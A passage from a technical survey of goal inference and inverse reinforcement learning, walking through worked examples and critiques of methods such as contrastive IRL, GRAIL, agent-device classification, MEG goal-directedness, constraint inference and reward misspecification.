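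The FB model in this comparison was at a disadvantage because it had to explore for itself, whereas FB methods usually learn from a large existing dataset. Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that a better exploration scheme might help it. They also trained an FB model offline on 2,000 expert trajectories of 1,025 steps each. This removed the need to explore, but the dataset had only about 2 million steps, and expert data contain little about what happens after a bad action. Another baseline was HILP, a pretrained model that arranges states so that the distance between two of them reflects how many steps separate them. Overall, Wantlin and colleagues claim that their approach outperforms earlier zero-shot imitation methods.

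A higher score than FB's could come from better goal inference or from better policies. Two further comparisons help to separate these explanations.

In the first experiment, both systems took the last state of the demonstration as the goal. FB's score was only a small fraction of contrastive IRL's on Ant, Reacher and Pusher. Since both inferred the goal in the same way, the gap must come from their policies. The result therefore supports the claim that policies for reaching goals are easier to learn by practice than policies for every possible reward. Wantlin and colleagues present it as evidence that explaining behaviour by goals works better than explaining it by rewards, but it doesn't support that broader claim because both systems were given a goal.

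In the second comparison, FB received the goal that contrastive IRL had inferred. FB did better with this goal than with the last state or the average of $B$, but still worse than contrastive IRL. So the inference helps, and contrastive IRL's policies account for at least part of its lead.

The theoretical objection to FB's visit rule applies only when the expert is slow to reach its goal, and neither comparison tests that case. If an Ant needs 200 steps to reach its target and waits there for the rest of a 1,025-step demonstration, it spends 80 per cent of the time at its goal, so counting visits would find the right place. FB's low scores on tasks like this need another explanation, such as poorly learned factors.

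### The last state as a guess

If the expert can reach its goal and stay there, the last state of a long enough demonstration is the goal, so an observer can identify it without a model of the expert. Wantlin and colleagues accept that taking the last state as the goal is a strong baseline for goal-reaching experts. This also makes Ant, Reacher and Pusher easy tests of inference, because few other goals would explain why an expert stands still for hundreds of steps.

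Taking the last state as the goal fails for a jump, because the Ant is at the top only for a moment. Suppose a jump lifts its body by one metre and the recording stops at a random time in the air. The body spends a fraction $\sqrt{0.1/1} \approx 0.32$ of the flight within ten centimetres of the top, so about two times in three the last state would understate the intended height by more than ten centimetres. If the recording stops after the landing, the inferred goal would be a position on the ground. Earlier steps are better evidence, since the force of the take-off determines how high the body will go.

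Wantlin and colleagues gave the trained policy the true goal instead of the inferred one to measure how much goal inference lowered the score. On Pusher, imitation became perfect, so most of the shortfall there came from inferring the wrong goal. On Ant, the score rose but stayed below 1. They attribute most of the shortfall on Ant to practice, because the policy had practiced on goals proposed by GoalKDE that differed from the test goals.

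The Ant result also shows that the imitation score can't measure whether the inferred goal is right, because an imitator with the correct goal can still score badly. An imitator can also score well with the wrong one, as when the traveller's imitator earns a flight lover's full reward despite assuming that the goal was the wedding. A direct measure would be the distance between the inferred goal and the true one, or the posterior probability of the true one.

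### Whole trajectories and single steps

Wantlin and colleagues compared the mean-field model, which has one factor per step, with a network that takes the whole trajectory as input. They tested both models with contrastive policies and with policies trained by *goal-conditioned behaviour cloning*, which takes a state that a run reached and trains the policy to repeat the actions that led there. The mean-field model did better in every environment with both kinds of policy.

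They take this as support for their corollary that the mean-field form loses no predictive power. But a large enough network that takes the whole trajectory as input could compute the same product of factors, so if it does worse, it is probably harder to train. An Ant demonstration of 1,025 steps contains about 38,000 numbers, whereas the mean-field network processes 37 at a time.

The test also can't detect the mean-field model's main fault, which is that it counts the same evidence more than once. The score depends only on which goal is most probable, and the repeated counting may not change that.

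### Goals from practice and goals from the test

The imitator has to choose its own practice goals. To measure how much this hurts performance, Wantlin and colleagues trained a second policy on the true distribution of test goals. Both policies used the mean-field model for inference. On Reacher, practising with GoalKDE gave nearly perfect scores. On Ant and Pusher, practising on the true goals worked better, and Wantlin and colleagues suggest that longer practice or a more sophisticated way of proposing goals would help.

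In some environments, GoalKDE did better than the policy trained on the true goals, which the paper attributes to GoalKDE's wider exploration. This is plausible, since a policy trained in unusual states may recover better from its own mistakes. But with a single seed, it is hard to rule out that the policy trained on the true goals had a bad run.

### Running, jumping and flipping

In the tests described so far, every expert was trying to reach a particular state. Wantlin and colleagues therefore also used tasks from the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, whose rewards do not specify a goal state. One task rewards the Ant for running forward at or above a minimum speed, and another rewards it for jumping to a target height. They trained these experts with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so the experts no longer came from the same family of algorithms as the imitator.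 These experiments are the most informative because the assumption that the expert is trying to reach a goal state can fail in them.

A position on the ground can't describe a jump or a speed, so Wantlin and colleagues expanded the goal to six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. They also increased practice from 30 million steps to 600 million. With this goal space, contrastive IRL had lower regret than FB, meaning its reward was closer to the expert's. For flips, they used a goal of three numbers, one for the speed of rotation around each axis.

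Whoever chose the goal space gave the imitator part of the answer, because they knew that the Ant would have to imitate flips and so counted rotation as a goal. An imitator that had to be ready for runs, jumps and flips would need all nine numbers. If we distinguish ten values of each number, two numbers give 100 possible goals, six give a million and nine give a billion. Not all of these are feasible, and Wantlin and colleagues suggest that infeasible practice goals may be one reason the true goals could work better in some environments.

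The six-number goal also fits running imperfectly. A runner passes each position once and has no reason to prefer any of them, but the inferred goal still includes a position. If that position is only a short way ahead, an imitator could run there at the right speed and then gain nothing by continuing. The method's lower regret than FB's doesn't rule this out, because it only compares two imitators, and both could have got the task wrong.

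### Where drivers are going

Older research on goal inference studied people whose destinations the researchers could check. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained a maximum-entropy model on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They tested how well it predicted a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination from only part of the route.

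To predict a destination, the observer needs the probability of an unfinished route. Let $R$ be the reward of the roads driven so far, and let $Z_{a \to b}$ be the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes from $a$ to $b$. Gaurav and Ziebart use the relation

$$p(\text{route so far} \mid g) = e^{R}\, \frac{Z_{\text{here} \to g}}{Z_{\text{start} \to g}}.$$

The reward for driving the roads is the same whatever the destination, so $e^R$ cancels when we compare destinations. The comparison then depends only on how much easier the drive has made it to reach each one.

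Suppose a taxi's first few turns raise the value of $Z$ for the airport from 0.02 to 0.10 and for the stadium from 0.10 to 0.20. The airport's value has grown five times and the stadium's has doubled, so the route favours the airport by 2.5 to 1, even though the stadium is still easier to reach. Dragan and colleagues' rule for robot motion has the same structure, but uses only the best way to finish instead of summing over all of them.

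The destination task has an advantage over the imitation score because the end of the trip shows directly whether the prediction was right. It also involves drivers who take wrong turns and have their own habits. But the model learned its road preferences from many trips, while contrastive IRL has no expert data before the demonstration.

### Reaching for a ball

In Gaurav and Ziebart's pointing data, 18 people steered the robot's arm by moving their own arms, and five balls hung on each side of the robot. Each person made 60 attempts, for a total of 1,080. The experimenters moved the balls between training and testing, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising positions. The observer had to choose among five balls, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

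The full set of accuracies, in per cent, compares both versions of the model with a rule that always picks the ball nearest to the robot's hand.

| Share of the path seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest ball | 21.4 | 28.6 | 58.6 | 100 |
| Model fitted to trajectories | 28.6 | 28.6 | 64.3 | 100 |
| Model fitted to goals | 28.6 | 35.7 | 92.8 | 100 |

Picking the nearest ball is the last-state guess applied to an unfinished movement. Early in the movement, every method is close to chance. Once the hand has covered 80 per cent of the path, the nearest-ball guess is always right, so the models cannot improve on it. They can only be clearly better between these two stages, and there the model fitted to trajectories is barely better than the nearest-ball guess.

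The 58.6 per cent accuracy reported for the nearest ball looks like a misprint. In all the other pointing results below 100 per cent, the published recall is half the accuracy, and here the recall is 39.3, which is half of 78.6. Like the other accuracies in the table, 78.6 per cent is a multiple of one fourteenth (11/14), and 58.6 is not. If the true figure is 78.6, the nearest ball beat the model fitted to trajectories by a wide margin, and only the model fitted to goals was useful.

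Both models also used a prior that favours balls near the hand, with probability falling exponentially with distance. Some of their accuracy therefore comes from the nearest-ball rule.

The second dataset consists of 120 videos of everyday activities such as making cereal and taking medicine. Gaurav and Ziebart divided these into short movements, such as reaching and pouring, and held back a tenth of each kind for testing. After 80 per cent of a movement, the model fitted to goals was right every time and the model fitted to trajectories was right 90.4 per cent of the time. Both reached 100 per cent at the end, which was almost guaranteed because Gaurav and Ziebart define the goal as the point where the movement ended. This definition makes the goal easy to check, but if someone reaches for the wrong box, that box is recorded as the goal.

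### Learning the expert's habits

A different approach to human imperfection is to learn how people behave for each goal, instead of deriving it from an assumption that they plan well. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, do this by training one policy per candidate goal from demonstrations whose goals they know. They then compare a new demonstration with every policy and pick the goal whose policy comes closest to the observed actions. The score for a goal is

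$$-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi_g(s_t)$ is the action that the policy predicts. If people's actions scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width, this ranks the goals in the same order as the product of action probabilities.

The baseline in a small grid world was GRAQL, which learns the value of each action for each goal. It turns these values into a policy $\pi_g$ for each goal $g$ by assuming that better actions are more likely, then scores the goal by the divergence between the observed actions and that policy. If we give each observed action a probability of 1, the divergence at each step is $-\log \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)$. GRAQL is then goal inference with equal priors and an assumed model of the expert, so the comparison is also relevant to contrastive IRL.

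In one test, a walker starts midway along the western edge of the grid and heads for a goal to the north-east or one to the south-east. The walker always goes north and then east to reach the north-east goal, and east and then south to reach the south-east goal. Both routes are as short as possible. An observer who assumes that people choose at random between equally short routes learns nothing about the goal from a first step east. But if the walker starts east on 95 per cent of trips to the south-east and 5 per cent of trips to the north-east, that step favours the south-east goal by 19 to 1.

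After 20 to 40 per cent of the walk, all three versions of GRAIL recognised the goal perfectly. GRAQL's *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than chance. The task is easy for any method that has learned the habit, since the first move reveals the goal, but the result shows that a model of efficient experts can fail to recognise the goal of a perfectly efficient expert.

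In another test, the walker makes pointless turns before every move but keeps to the same route. The table gives the average F1 scores after 30 per cent of the walk for GRAQL and for GRAIL with behaviour cloning or one of two adversarial methods, GAIL and AIRL.

| Walker | Candidate goals | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes pointless turns | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
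| Makes pointless turns | 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Makes pointless turns | 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Takes the shortest route | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Takes the shortest route | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Takes the shortest route | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The assumed model works well when it is correct. Learning from demonstrations helps most when that model is wrong and there are many possible goals. With six goals and pointless turns, cloning scored 0.27 higher than GRAQL. Each average covers ten tasks, and scores varied widely across them, with standard deviations of 0.17 for cloning and 0.26 for GRAQL, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

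GRAQL's drop is less clearly due to the assumption of good planning. Turns that cancel out should leave the odds between goals roughly unchanged, even if the observer's model treats those turns as very unlikely. GRAQL may also have poor value estimates for the unusual positions the turns lead to, because it rarely visited them in training. An exact model of a careless planner might have done better.

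Elhadad and colleagues also simulated a robot arm reaching for one of four targets and showed each method only the first 2 per cent of the movement. They compared GRAIL with DRACO, which trains a policy for each goal by reinforcement learning. When they added random noise to the arm's actions, GRAIL with behaviour cloning was the most accurate method at every noise level.

GRAIL needs a fixed list of goals and demonstrations of each one, seven per goal in the grid and 150 for the arm. It can't recognise a goal that nobody has demonstrated, a limitation that contrastive IRL's solitary practice is meant to address. Elhadad and colleagues generated all the demonstrations themselves, so the results show that GRAIL can learn habits that a programmer has built in, but real people may be less regular.

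## When the expert has no single goal, or chooses differently from the model

The goal posterior always sums to one over the goals on the observer's list, so it favours some goal even if the expert has none. Suppose the three-step traveller flips a coin whenever he can choose between staying at home and boarding. He takes the path FFW half the time, because it requires only one flip to land on "board". The model gives FFW a probability of 0.77 if the goal is the wedding, so the path is only 1.5 times as likely for a wedding-goer as for a coin-flipper. If the observer adds coin-flipping to the three goals and gives all four the same prior, the posterior probabilities after FFW are 0.44 for the wedding, 0.29 for coin-flipping and 0.27 for the flight.

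The coin-flipper has no goal, but an observer who leaves coin-flipping off the list becomes more certain of one as the evidence grows. The coin-flipper takes FFW on half of the trips, HFF on a quarter, and HHF and HHH on an eighth each. Of the three goals, the wedding fits this mixture best, and each trip raises the log-odds of the wedding over the flight by 0.20 on average. After about 23 trips, the observer is 99 per cent sure that the coin-flipper wants to attend the wedding.

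The denominator of Bayes' rule, $p(\tau)$, cancels when the observer compares goals, but a very low value means that none of the goals explains the demonstration well. What counts as too low depends on what else could have produced the behaviour, so the observer needs a rival explanation for comparison.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supply one. They contrast an *agent*, which chooses its actions to reach a goal, with a *device*, which simply reacts to its inputs. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when this helps us to predict it. With equal priors on the two explanations, the probability of an agent is

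$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{M_g(\tau)}{M_g(\tau) + M_d(\tau)},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all goals, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over all devices.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. If the object is a device, it chooses its move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these, and each can lead to any of four moves, which gives $4^{24}$ possible devices, or about $10^{14}$, before allowing for random errors. If the object is an agent, it makes one of the best moves towards its balloon, apart from errors at some unknown rate. They average over all error rates from 0 to 1, so the observer doesn't have to guess the agent's rate.

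When the object went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, but the odds were higher, nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. An object that ran in circles or followed the walls was classified as a device.

They also had the object make 100 random moves, and the test gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. But an object moving at random isn't reacting to its surroundings either. Pure chance gives the 100 moves a log-probability of $-138.6$, compared with $-141.6$ for the devices and $-144.1$ for the agents. If we add pure chance as a third explanation with the same prior, its probability is 95 per cent. The test has the same weakness as the goal posterior, since it divides all of the probability among the explanations on the list.

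### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a scale instead of two categories. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the extent to which the hypothesis that someone is pursuing a reward helps to predict their actions. For a reward $U$ and a policy $\pi$,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\right].$$

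Here $\pi_\beta$ is the maximum-entropy policy for $U$ with temperature $1/\beta$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The measure is the model's score for predicting the behaviour at the best-fitting temperature, minus the score of a random guess.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its MEG is 0.19. If it always does, its MEG is $\log 2$, or 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions. Doubling the reward doesn't change MEG, because the best-fitting $\beta$ halves. Negative values of $\beta$ are allowed, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also has an MEG of 0.69. MEG is zero for anything that the actions can't influence, such as an airline seat assigned by coin toss.

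MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid with a cliff along one edge. The walker's MEG fell towards zero as they made its choices more random. When they enlarged the target area but kept the walker optimal, its MEG for the true reward also fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The partition function has a similar effect in goal inference. The MEG for the best-fitting reward, however, stayed high, because the walker headed for the nearest part of the target and so appeared to want that part in particular.

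The observer can replace the expectation with an average over recorded trajectories. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is true for any fixed $\beta$, but choosing the best $\beta$ after seeing the data inflates the score. Someone who flips a coin to make a single choice between two actions always gets the maximum score of 0.69, because an extreme $\beta$ predicts that one choice perfectly, so the score can't show that he chose at random. If he faces the same choice ten times, he scores 0.53 on average out of a possible 6.93, and the score is usually low enough to show it.

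A high score also doesn't identify the expert's final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. The woman's first two steps affect her chance of reaching the bakery only through where they leave her, so they score at least as high for the far end of the bridge as for the bakery.

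The MEG score depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, while an expert may seem aimless if the observer doesn't measure what the expert cares about. Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, which an imitator with a simulator can do.

This suggests checking the assumption of a single goal by comparing the highest MEG for any goal reward with the highest MEG for any reward that depends on the state. A man walking his dog round the park could score low on the first and high on the second, which would mean that he has a purpose but no single destination.

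### Turning a reward into a goal

There is a way to describe even the dog-walker's reward as a goal. Zheng, Bastankhah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, show how to convert any reward problem into a goal problem by enlarging the world:

1. Rescale the reward so that it lies between 0 and 1.
2. Add two states that nobody can leave, success ($g_+$) and failure ($g_-$).
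3. At each step, let the original world continue with probability $\gamma$. Otherwise, end the journey, in success with probability $r(s,a)$ and in failure with probability $1 - r(s,a)$.

The journey survives its first $t$ steps with probability $\gamma^t$, and then ends in success with probability $(1-\gamma)\,r(s_t,a_t)$. The total probability of success is therefore

$$p(g_+) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

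which is the original discounted reward times a constant. The policy most likely to reach $g_+$ is the one that was optimal in the original world.

The woman who wants the bakery and fears the dog could have a reward of 1 for each step that ends at the bakery, $-10$ for each step that ends at the dog's corner and 0 for every other step. Rescaled, these rewards become 1, 0 and $10/11$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the probability of success is 0.975 if she walks to the bakery and stays there, and 0.909 if she wanders around without reaching either corner.

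The proof is about optimal policies. For a maximum-entropy expert to make the same mistakes in the enlarged world, the temperature has to be divided by the same factor as the reward. In this example the factor is 110, because the rescaling divides the reward by 11 and ending the journey one time in ten divides it by another 10.

The conversion doesn't make the observer's task easier. Everyone in the enlarged world has the same goal, $g_+$, and a woman who fears the dog differs from one who doesn't only in her chances of success at each step. These hundred chances, one for each combination of corner and action, are the unknown reward. The observer can't see them either, because nobody in the real town moves to a success or failure state. Wantlin and colleagues mention the conversion but note that the larger state space could be difficult to design. An observer with a short list of possible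 rewards could build an enlarged world for each and compare how well these worlds explain the demonstration, but this is the same as comparing the rewards directly.

### Several goals in a row

A simpler model can handle an expert who pursues one goal and then another. Orseau and colleagues let the agent change goals with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. In one run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The log-probability of its moves was $-92.1$ for an agent with a single goal, $-64.5$ for a device and $-30.3$ for an agent that could switch goals. Without switching, the observer would have concluded that the object was a device.

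A sequence of goals can explain any walk perfectly if it includes every corner of the walk, so the prior has to give each switch between goals a low probability. With four possible goals, adding a switch at step 20 to a sequence multiplies its prior probability by about $1/21 \times 1/4$. The observer therefore infers a switch only if it makes the observed actions more than about 84 times as probable.

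Even with the right sequence of goals, the imitator can fail by pursuing them one at a time. *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) studies demonstrations that consist of a few partly described checkpoints. Suppose a courier has to cross a river and then deliver a parcel that must stay dry. The first checkpoint gives only the courier's position, on the far bank. Swimming gets him there in one step, while the bridge, which is open half the time, takes two steps on average. An imitator that minimizes the time to the far bank will swim and get the parcel wet, so it can't complete the delivery.

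Rupf and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the imitator pursues each goal optimally and always recognises when it has reached one. Their proof uses a small world with the same structure as the river. The problem disappears if each goal describes the whole state, here the far bank with a dry parcel, but then the demonstrator has to specify every detail.

Their alternative is to plan for all of the checkpoints together. A learned model of the world predicts which states a plan will visit, and the imitator looks for a plan whose states best match the checkpoints. It measures the mismatch by *optimal transport*, which pairs the states with the checkpoints in the way that minimizes the total estimated number of steps from states to checkpoints. Swimming leaves the last checkpoint out of reach, so its mismatch is high. The imitator can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, so it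 can still miss a trap beyond them. The measure also ignores order, so a plan that visits the right places in reverse scores just as well.

### Forbidden places

The woman's fear of the dog is closer to a constraint than to a goal. Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward and look for places that the expert must avoid. If outcomes are certain, forbidding a place $c$ removes every trajectory through it from the partition function. The remaining trajectories become more probable, so if none of the $N$ demonstrations passes through $c$, their log-probability rises by

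$$-N \log\big(1 - p(c)\big),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability that a trajectory would have passed through $c$ without the constraint.

Suppose a careful walker goes from the eastern end of the bridge to the north-east corner. There are ten shortest routes, and three of them pass the bakery. If she takes one that avoids it, the evidence favors the bakery being out of bounds by $1/0.7$, or about 1.4 to 1. After twenty such walks, it is about 1,250 to 1.

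A single demonstration therefore provides little evidence about constraints, but forbidding every place that the expert might have visited and didn't fits the demonstration slightly better, so an algorithm that accepts small gains will invent constraints. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, found this even with twenty demonstrations. Ten came from an expert who preferred to walk on grass and ten from one who preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm wasn't given the experts' preferences or told which demonstrations belonged to whom. It sorted the demonstrations into groups, estimated each group's preferences and searched for cells that were forbidden to everyone. It correctly forbade the water, but also several dry cells that neither expert had visited.

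### Asking for an explanation

An expert can also supply the missing information in words. *Masked IRL* (2026) describes a method that uses a large language model to infer from an instruction which parts of the state matter, then learns a reward that ignores the rest. For the simulated Ant, the sentence "only its position on the ground matters" would reduce the goal from nine numbers to two before the observer sees any steps.

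An instruction lets the user choose the goal space, as the researchers did in the Ant experiments. But a vague or misunderstood instruction can exclude the true goal.

### The wrong temperature

Even if the expert has a single goal, the observer may be wrong about how carefully the expert pursues it. Suppose the traveller stays at home for one step and then boards, taking the path HFF. If each step at the goal multiplies a path's weight by $x = 10$, the probability of the wedding is 0.14. If $x = 2$, it is 0.29, because missing the wedding by mistake is then more plausible. The flight is more probable than the wedding in both cases, and this is true for any $x$ above 1, since

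$$\frac{x^2}{1 + x + 2x^2} > \frac{1}{3 + x} \quad\text{is equivalent to}\quad (x-1)(x+1)^2 > 0.$$

So after a single trip by either FFW or HFF, a wrong temperature changes how confident the observer is but not which of these two goals the observer considers more likely. Over many trips, it can change which goal seems more likely too. Suppose the traveller loves flying but is very careless, with $x = 1.5$, and the observer assumes $x = 10$. The traveller stays at home for all three steps on one trip in seven. The observer's model gives this a probability of only 1/211 for a flight lover, but 1/13 for a wedding-goer, for whom staying at home makes no further difference once he has missed the wedding. On average, each trip raises the log-odds of the wedding over flying by 0.07, so after about 63 trips the observer is 99 per cent sure of the wrong goal.

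The observer can partly fix this problem by treating the temperature as unknown, as Orseau and colleagues do with the error rate. If the observer considers $x = 2$ and $x = 10$ equally likely for every goal, the probability of the wedding is 0.22 after HFF. With more trips, the observer also learns which temperature fits better.

### The wrong map

People also make mistakes because they misunderstand the world. Suppose the woman wants to go to the bakery but believes the only bridge is on the northernmost street. She walks north and east to the corner where she expects to find it, then tries to keep going east. The river stops her, and she tries again.

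Suppose an expert who is wrong about the town's layout walks to a corner on the riverbank and repeatedly tries to step into the river. Each attempt leaves her where she is, so an observer who assumes that she knows the town will think she is choosing to stay and conclude that she wants to be on that corner. An imitator would walk to the riverbank and stand there.

If the observer also considers that she may have the wrong map, the observer can detect the mistake from her attempts. A careful expert who wanted to stay on that corner would have three equally good actions: staying put, stepping north out of town, or stepping east into the river. She would therefore choose east only a third of the time. Someone who expected a bridge would almost always go east, so each attempt favours the wrong-map explanation by about 3 to 1. After four attempts the evidence favours it by about 81 to 1, and an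 imitator that infers the bakery is her goal can use the real bridge to get there.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, learn such beliefs from data. They watch a person perform tasks with known rewards, then look for the transition probabilities under which the person's actions would have been sensible. They use the soft value recursion to connect beliefs to actions. In a new task, they keep the beliefs fixed and infer the reward.

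One known task usually isn't enough to infer what the expert believes her actions do. If the observer has only seen her walk to the bakery, she might believe that a step in any direction leads to the best possible place for getting there. Several tasks rule out such beliefs because the same beliefs have to explain her actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also inferred people's beliefs more accurately by assuming that people expect only outcomes that some action could really produce.

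In a simulated grid world, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the rewards of experts with false beliefs, but it succeeded when Reddy and colleagues gave it the beliefs their method had learned. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

In another test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then used this model of the game to work out what the player meant each action to achieve, and carried out the action that would achieve it. With this help, the players' rate of successful landings rose significantly. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement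 that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The improvement is weaker evidence about the players' beliefs, which nobody could measure directly. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have made the game easier regardless of what the players believed.

### When both the goal and the mistakes are unknown

Without tasks whose rewards are known, false beliefs and other errors create a new ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, separate behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns a reward into actions. The woman's behaviour fits at least three combinations:

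- She wants to be at the bakery and plans well.
- She wants to be anywhere but the bakery and always plans as badly as possible.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine that happens to end at the bakery.

No amount of behaviour can distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same actions in every state. For example, the maximum-entropy model's policy depends only on the reward divided by the temperature, so changing the sign of both leaves the policy unchanged. This is why MEG gives the same score to a mouse that always seeks cheese and one that always avoids it.

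Armstrong and Mindermann also show that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. "She plans as badly as possible" is barely longer than "she plans well", and explaining her behavior as a fixed routine requires no reward. The observer must also assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want.

This result applies when the observer allows every possible planner. Goal inference avoids it by assuming a positive temperature and a particular planner, and Reddy and colleagues avoid it by using known tasks. GRAIL, which learns habits for each goal, also uses demonstrations whose goals are known. All of these methods rely on an assumption or on information that the new demonstration doesn't contain.

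### How much a small error matters

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In a single choice, a maximum-entropy expert's reward for action $a$ exceeds the reward for action $b$ by

$$r(a) - r(b) = \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}.$$

Suppose the woman dislikes the dog so much that she would deliberately step towards it only once in a million times, but she steps in the wrong direction by accident once in a thousand times. The accidents change the probability of each action by at most 0.001, but an observer who treats them as choices infers a reward difference of 6.9 instead of the true 13.8. This error grows without limit as the deliberate choice becomes rarer.

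A small error in an action's probability can cause a large error in $\log \pi$ when that probability is tiny. If every action has a probability of at least $\delta$ for both the real expert and the model, and the model's probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon$, the error in each $\log \pi$ is at most $\epsilon/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.1.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give more general versions of both results in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, and identify conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. The main condition is that the log-probability of the behaviour is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward's parameters, so that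 a small change in the behaviour can't move the best-fitting reward very far.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) assumes that the observer knows the expert's whole policy and allows any reward. Under these assumptions, a wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, but even a small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can be harmful.

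Potential shaping explains the problem with discounting. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 can't distinguish a reward from a version with $0.91\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ added to it. If the expert's real discount factor is 0.9, the added term amounts to an extra reward of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ for arriving at $s'$, which outweighs everything else if $\Phi$ is large enough.

Restricting the reward to goals largely reverses these conclusions. The restriction excludes the shaped versions, and if outcomes are certain, a careful woman takes a shortest route to the bakery whatever her discount factor. But it also fixes the reward's scale, so the inferred reward can't be rescaled to compensate for a wrong temperature. This is why the observer in the earlier example mistook the careless flight lover for a wedding-goer.

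The inequality that accompanied the repaired theorem gives a more reassuring result for goals. If the training prior is right and training succeeds, the average error in the goal posterior is no larger than the divergence between the expert's behaviour and the model's. For example, a divergence of 0.02 means that the probability given to any goal is wrong by at most 0.1 on average. This bound is possible partly because the error in a probability is limited, whereas a reward can be wrong by any amount.

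But the divergence is small only if the model allows for people's mistakes. At the temperature that Wantlin and colleagues report, a one-step delay is $e^{7290}$ times less likely than no delay. A walker who delays by one step once in a hundred choices would therefore add about 73 to the divergence per choice, on average. The bound would then guarantee nothing, although the inferred goal might still be right.

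The observer can also do without a model of mistakes and assume only an upper limit on the reward that the expert loses, as Kim and colleagues do. By taking HFF, the traveller loses no reward if he loves flying, one step's worth if he wanted to attend the wedding, and two steps' worth if he wanted to stay at home. An observer who allows for a loss of one step's worth keeps the flight and the wedding as possible goals, whatever caused the delay.

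The rule gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show which of the remaining goals is more likely. After FFW, it keeps both the flight and the wedding even if the observer allows for no loss. Setting the limit too high leaves more goals than necessary, while setting it too low may eliminate the true goal, which later demonstrations can't restore.
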